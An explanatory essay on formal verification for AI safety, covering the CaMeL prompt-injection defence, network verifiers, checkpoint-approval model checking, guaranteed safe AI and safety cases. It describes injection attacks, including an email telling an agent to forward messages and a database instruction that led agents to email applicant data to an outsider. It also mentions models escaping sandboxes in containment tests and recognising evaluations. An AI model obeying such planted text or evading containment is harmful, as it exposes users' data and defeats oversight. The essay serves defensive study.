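Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the outside text but cannot call any tools. Suppose a borrower asks the agent to send Emma the due date from the library's latest email. The program could look like this:

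```
notice = read_latest_email("library")
date = quarantined_model("Find the due date", notice)
send_email("emma@example.org", date)
```

If the email contains an instruction to forward all the borrower's messages to a stranger, it may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be a value for "date". The program has no step that forwards messages, and the email cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity: the agent can only follow a plan determined by trusted information. Outside text can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes.

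Outside text can also corrupt data. If the program took Emma's address from the email, an attacker could substitute another. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks policies before every tool call. A policy could require that the address come from the user, but it would not stop the attacker from changing the due date, because the date has to come from the email.

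CaMeL has no machine-checked proof. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's developers acknowledged this lack of formality. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, such as dynamic types, prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) reports completion rates for CaMeL of 38% with one model and 40% with another. Both sets of figures come from developers of rival systems, who had little reason to optimize CaMeL's performance.

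Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a smaller loss on a different set of tasks where several agents work together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. These tests ran without security policies, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. One reason for the loss is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output without seeing any of it. Policies also block some tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, CaMeL and their extension of it both blocked 17.

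Some models now resist the standard attacks without CaMeL. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.5. That result covers only the attacks they tried, whereas CaMeL's restriction also applies to new attacks.

The restriction does not automatically extend to systems of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One CaMeL agent read the database, and a second included a summary of the contents in its message to a third, whose job was to send notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

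Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered performance on the cooperative tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses model checking on the privileged model's program before it runs, so it can enforce rules about the whole plan, such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens is eventually resolved or escalated". If the check fails, the privileged model receives the counterexample and tries to repair its program. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows only that CaMeLoT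 can enforce more kinds of rule. Some rules can still be checked only when the program runs, because they depend on facts such as who can currently read a shared file.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that fake cookie banners could mislead such agents even with additional defences.

### Bounds on a network's outputs

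A neural network verifier analyses the network's own calculations, whereas permission rules restrict a model from outside. The verifier tries to prove that a claim about the output holds for every input in some range. For an image classifier, the claim might be that the label stays the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1%.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and its output y should never exceed 1.5:

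- h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The simplest verifier computes a range for each value, much as Astrée does for avionics code. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because the ranges omit the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive.

It can recover this information by splitting the range at x = 0.5. In the lower half, h₁ is always 0, so y = h₂, which is at most 1. In the upper half, h₂ is 0, and y is again at most 1. The claim is therefore true for all of the infinitely many inputs. But each neuron of this type can be either zero or positive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splits.

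By 2024, leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could prove properties of image networks with millions of parameters, usually for very small changes to a single image. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Besides size, another obstacle is defining the inputs and outputs exactly. "Every pixel within 1%" defines an exact set of images, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "every way of asking this question". The claim about the output is also harder to state for a chatbot, because an acceptable answer can be worded in countless ways.

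### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Verifying a network could take less work if we knew how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by identifying what each part of a network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such explanations to prove minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These transformers are meant to output the largest of a few numbers.

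The most direct proof runs the network on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the network pays most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. If a share w of the attention goes to the largest number, let this favour the right answer by at least 10w points, while the rest of the attention favours a wrong answer by at most 30(1 − w). (These figures are invented.) The network must be right whenever

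10w > 30(1 − w),

which means whenever w > 0.75. A program can calculate how strongly each number attracts attention by looking at pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096. It can then work out for how many inputs w must exceed 0.75, and their share of all inputs is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

People who rely on the bound do not have to trust the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will be low but still true. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked on the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a better explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

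The main obstacle is the part of the network's behaviour that the explanation leaves out. These leftovers have no known pattern, so the proof must cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer at once. A hundred random leftovers of 0.1 points each would typically add up to about one point, but the proof has to allow for ten. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the strict guarantee. Their transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard components, and the task had an exact right answer.

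### Why "honest" and "harmless" resist definition

Most requests to a chatbot have no such answer. Developers therefore describe the conduct they want in ordinary language, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. These documents leave room for judgement, whereas a specification that a tool can check must define in advance which behaviour is acceptable.

For honesty, a developer might start with the rule

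says(p) ⇒ true(p).

A rule that a model may state only what is true would count every mistake as a lie and forbid fiction, and a tool could apply it only to statements whose truth it can determine. A rule that the model may state only what it believes is closer to the usual meaning of honesty, but researchers have no agreed definition of what a network believes. A model that never answers would satisfy both rules, and both permit statements that are true but misleading. If a borrower asks whether she can take *Ulysses* home today, "there is a copy on the shelf" is true but deceptive if the copy is reserved for someone else. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover what each listener is likely to conclude.

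Harm depends on what people do with an answer and on what would have happened without it. The same table of drug doses can help a nurse or a poisoner. Safety and liveness properties concern one run at a time, but deciding whether an answer made things worse requires comparing the actual run with one that never happened. People also disagree about which harms are serious enough to justify refusing a request.

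Engineers can still formalise small parts of honesty. When a coding agent reports that version v of a program passes its tests, a tool can require the log to contain a complete, failure-free test run of exactly that version. AWS's rules about sequences can similarly stop an agent from making up data between two tool calls, for example by requiring a refund to match the amount the agent looked up.

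*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates written instructions into formal rules in the Cedar language. A program checks the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, but whether they reflect the spirit of the instructions remains a matter of judgement.

CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from a user's request. In one example, the user asks an agent to check past transactions and change a password if anything looks suspicious. A formula can require that a password change still be possible after the check, and a model checker can confirm this for the agent's plan. But the formula does not define "suspicious", so when the plan runs, a model has to decide which transactions are suspicious.

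## What level of formal description would change a frontier developer's decisions?

A frontier developer has to decide whether to continue a training run, release a model, give an agent access to something, halt a job or spend more on security. A formal check could affect each of these decisions if someone with enough authority acts on the result:

| Decision | Result that would change it | Who would have to act |
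|---|---|---|
| Continue a training run | A path from the job to the internet that a single break-in would open | The network's engineers, and whoever can hold the run |
| Release a model | A sequence of steps that publishes a model without the required approvals | The release engineers |
| Give an agent access | A series of permitted calls with a forbidden effect | The owner of the data or tool |
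| Halt a job | A crash or delay that keeps the job running past its deadline | The engineers who run the servers, before any emergency |
| Spend on security | A gap that no defence covers, or a proof that one defence makes another unnecessary | The managers who set the budget |

OpenAI faced the first of these decisions in August 2026, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Staff also reviewed the affected workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A formal check of each workload's network connections would fit easily into this review, because a workload that failed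 would stay paused.

A check could also affect spending. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. In August, the company required this monitoring for training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The cost of a job involving these models therefore already depends on whether the job has tools, which a program could determine from the job's permissions.

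Release decisions depend more on judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Its leadership decides whether the safeguards are enough, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A tool can check that users get the model the leadership approved, but it cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

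### Approving a name instead of a model

An invented example shows how that could go wrong. During training, a company regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights. The name "candidate" refers to the checkpoint that the company is considering for release. Three kinds of step are possible:

- **Review:** Reviewers test the checkpoint that "candidate" refers to, and record that "candidate" is approved.
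- **Move:** The training team makes "candidate" refer to a newer checkpoint.
- **Deploy:** If "candidate" is approved, the release software serves whichever checkpoint the name refers to.

The property is that users never get an unreviewed checkpoint. For every checkpoint c,

served(c) ⇒ reviewed(c).

With an older checkpoint A and a newer one B, this design has 12 reachable states. One of them violates the property, and the shortest trace to it has three steps:

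| Step | "candidate" refers to | Reviewed | Approved | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Review | A | A | "candidate" | nothing |
| Move | B | A | "candidate" | nothing |
| Deploy | B | A | "candidate" | B |

Everyone followed the procedure, but users now have a model that nobody reviewed. Reviewing B afterwards would make the property true again, but users would already have spent time with an unreviewed model.

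The fix is to approve the checkpoint's hash, a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. Review now records the hash of the checkpoint that the reviewers tested, and Deploy works only if

hash(c) ∈ approved.

The training team can still move the name whenever it likes. All 11 reachable states of the new design satisfy the property.

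The guarantee assumes that nobody can make two different checkpoints with the same hash. It also requires the release software to calculate the hash from the weights it loads. If the software checks a file and loads it later, someone could replace the file in between, much as DynamoDB's plan went out of date after the Enactor had checked it. If a company compresses a model before serving it, the hash changes, so reviewers would have to test the compressed version or trust the compression program. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters and tools, so the approval should cover those too.

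The guarantee still doesn't cover the quality of the review. If the reviewers had run one easy test, or none, the model checker would explore the same 11 states and report the same success.

### Proofs about effects on the world

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model. For an AI system that designs medicines, the specification could limit how harmful the molecules are, and the world model would have to predict what they do in the body.

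Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator is a level 1 world model, while level 3 requires cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited. At level 4, the model must be a proved abstraction of the laws of physics. Specifications go up to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. The checkpoint rule would be a level 3 specification, the level for handwritten specifications of limited properties.

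Advocates of formal guarantees argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems. Red teams may miss serious failures, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

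Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only provable compliance with human requirements can guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). They say developers can control an AI system without understanding it by requiring it to prove that each action it recommends is safe. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell drugs without them. He describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm from a neural network trained to add numbers, wrote it as a Python program, and proved the program correct for all numbers. However, most of what people want from an AGI lacks the exact specification that addition has.

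### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term because proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

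Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus does to a person, researchers would have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The starting data would be just as hard to get. A map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

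Dalrymple and colleagues had answered part of this objection in advance. A world model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, and the AI system must then be safe for all of them. AWS's engineers similarly let a guest's memory hold any values in their proofs about Firecracker. The drawback is that a system may have to be extremely cautious to be safe whatever people do.

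A commenter on Dickson's essay also objected that the proposals are narrower than he suggests. A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens needs no simulation of the body, because it can compare each order with a list. The objection answers Dickson for known pathogens but not for new ones, which are the harder problem.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also replies that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is less convincing because an attacker needs a model that is good enough for only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

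Small errors in a world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of a proof that covers n steps, with a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the error rate per step, ε, is one in a thousand and the number of steps, n, is 1,000, the proof guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and someone would have to justify that rate with evidence from outside the proof.

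Dickson accepts that models can produce useful estimates. Structural engineers use models this way, and bridges became safer without anyone proving that they could not fall down. The history of bridges therefore supports Dickson's position as well as that of Dalrymple and colleagues.

He was less successful in predicting that AI would not greatly help formal verification until it was too late, since AI agents now write proofs about real software in weeks. But his prediction was mainly about modelling the physical world, and quick proofs about code do not show that he was wrong about that.

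An intermediate view is that developers should prove things about infrastructure and interfaces. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling biology well enough would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". But he broadly favours using AI to build formally verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for AI safety work.

Dickson's main objection doesn't apply to such software, because code and access rules are systems of symbols. The disagreement is therefore partly about which harms matter most. If a model in training could do serious damage only by reaching the internet or copying its weights, proofs about the infrastructure would address much of the danger. They would do little to stop a released model from giving someone harmful advice, because the developer deliberately lets users receive the model's answers.

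### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this demonstration would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against such a guarantee.

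ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning phase in late 2025. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple says he told colleagues that they would probably select none of the applicant teams. He expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer raised the idea of stopping the phase immediately.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of its aims, she explains that it moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. The programme also dropped the gatekeeper as its main goal, because timely international agreement on one had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and cites the seL4 helicopter as evidence that this can work. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, helped manage the helicopter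 project at DARPA.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects on proofs for production software and hardware, with £22 million between them. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

This brings ARIA much closer to the middle position, but it does not show that Dickson was right. ARIA's stated reasons were fast progress in AI and slow progress in international politics, and Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. She also describes a problem much like the one with the checkpoints. People who receive a proof from another organisation need a good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

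### Where a formal claim fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this training run will not cause a catastrophe", and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. A formal proof can support one of the smaller claims, much as proofs about individual functions count towards the certification of an Airbus. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" for frontier training. It warned that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

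Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Several of its eight main claims are about the models themselves, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are about whether safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. These safeguards include security for the weights, review of code changes, and sandboxes for training and evaluation.

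Formal claims are best suited to supporting claims about safeguards. For example, Anthropic could support a claim about a sandbox with a proof that no program inside it can open a connection to the internet. The proof would not reduce uncertainty about the models' aims and capabilities. As with the helicopter, it would also not cover harm through permitted channels, such as faulty code that a model writes for Anthropic's engineers.

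*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the 186-page report, calls the misalignment argument more formalised than the report's arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons. But its claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which no tool can check. For example, Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to conclude that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Each line supports at most "unlikely" by itself, and together they can support "very unlikely" only if they do not share a weakness. A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

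### What METR's judgement rested on

In October, METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

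They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access to non-public data for another review, published in November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

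These judgements rest on experts' reading of evidence that the developer mostly produced. A proof about Anthropic's sandboxes would probably not have changed METR's conclusion in October, because the conclusion did not depend much on the sandboxes. If models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, such a conclusion will have to rely on safeguards or alignment, and a failed check of a safeguard could then be a reason not to continue.

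### Five levels of description

Statistical bounds fall between proofs about software and proofs about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is slightly generous, because by the same calculation as for the halt drills, engineers who want 95% confidence could claim only a rate below about three failures per million miles, and only if road conditions stay the same.

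Combining safeguards can give much stronger bounds. If two monitors each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. But monitors built on the same model may miss the same attacks.

| Level | Decision it serves | Link to the running system | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | What an agent or a training job may access | Close, if the system enforces the same rules that the tool checks | There is a way around the point of enforcement |
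| Process models | Whether to rely on a release or halt procedure | Weak, unless engineers keep comparing the model with the software and its logs | The software or the staff do something that the model leaves out |
| Code proofs | Whether to ship a component, or to drop another defence around it | Close, but only for the version that the proof covers | The specification is too weak, or an assumption is false |
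| Statistical bounds | Whether failures are rare enough to continue or release | Direct, because the tests run on the real model | Real use differs from the tests, or the model recognises them |
| Proofs about real-world effects | Whether an AI system may act in a whole field, such as medicine | Only as good as the world model | The world model is wrong, or the specification omits a harm |

The highest level would serve the most important decisions, but no one can reach it. For now, a developer is more likely to act on the first three, because their counterexamples identify something an engineer can fix. If a check shows that release software can serve the wrong checkpoint, the developer can stop the release without first settling what "safe" means. Statistical bounds can affect larger decisions, but people still have to choose the acceptable rate and judge whether the tests resemble real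 use.

### Has a formal check changed such a decision yet?

It is unclear whether a formal check has ever changed a frontier developer's decision to train, release or halt a model. OpenAI attributes its August pause to the incident, the evidence about Astra and its own research progress, and its explanation mentions no formal check.

In October, OpenAI resumed frontier training after strengthening its containment and testing it with attacks by its strongest models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the models' findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. Such attacks can expose connections that engineers would have left out of a formal diagram.

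Formal methods have been applied to some of a developer's ordinary software. For example, Boris Cherny formalised Anthropic's agent toolkit and got 16 proposed code fixes from it. The fixes did not concern whether to train or release a model.

Developers publish only part of their reasoning, so a formal check may have influenced a decision without anyone outside the company knowing.
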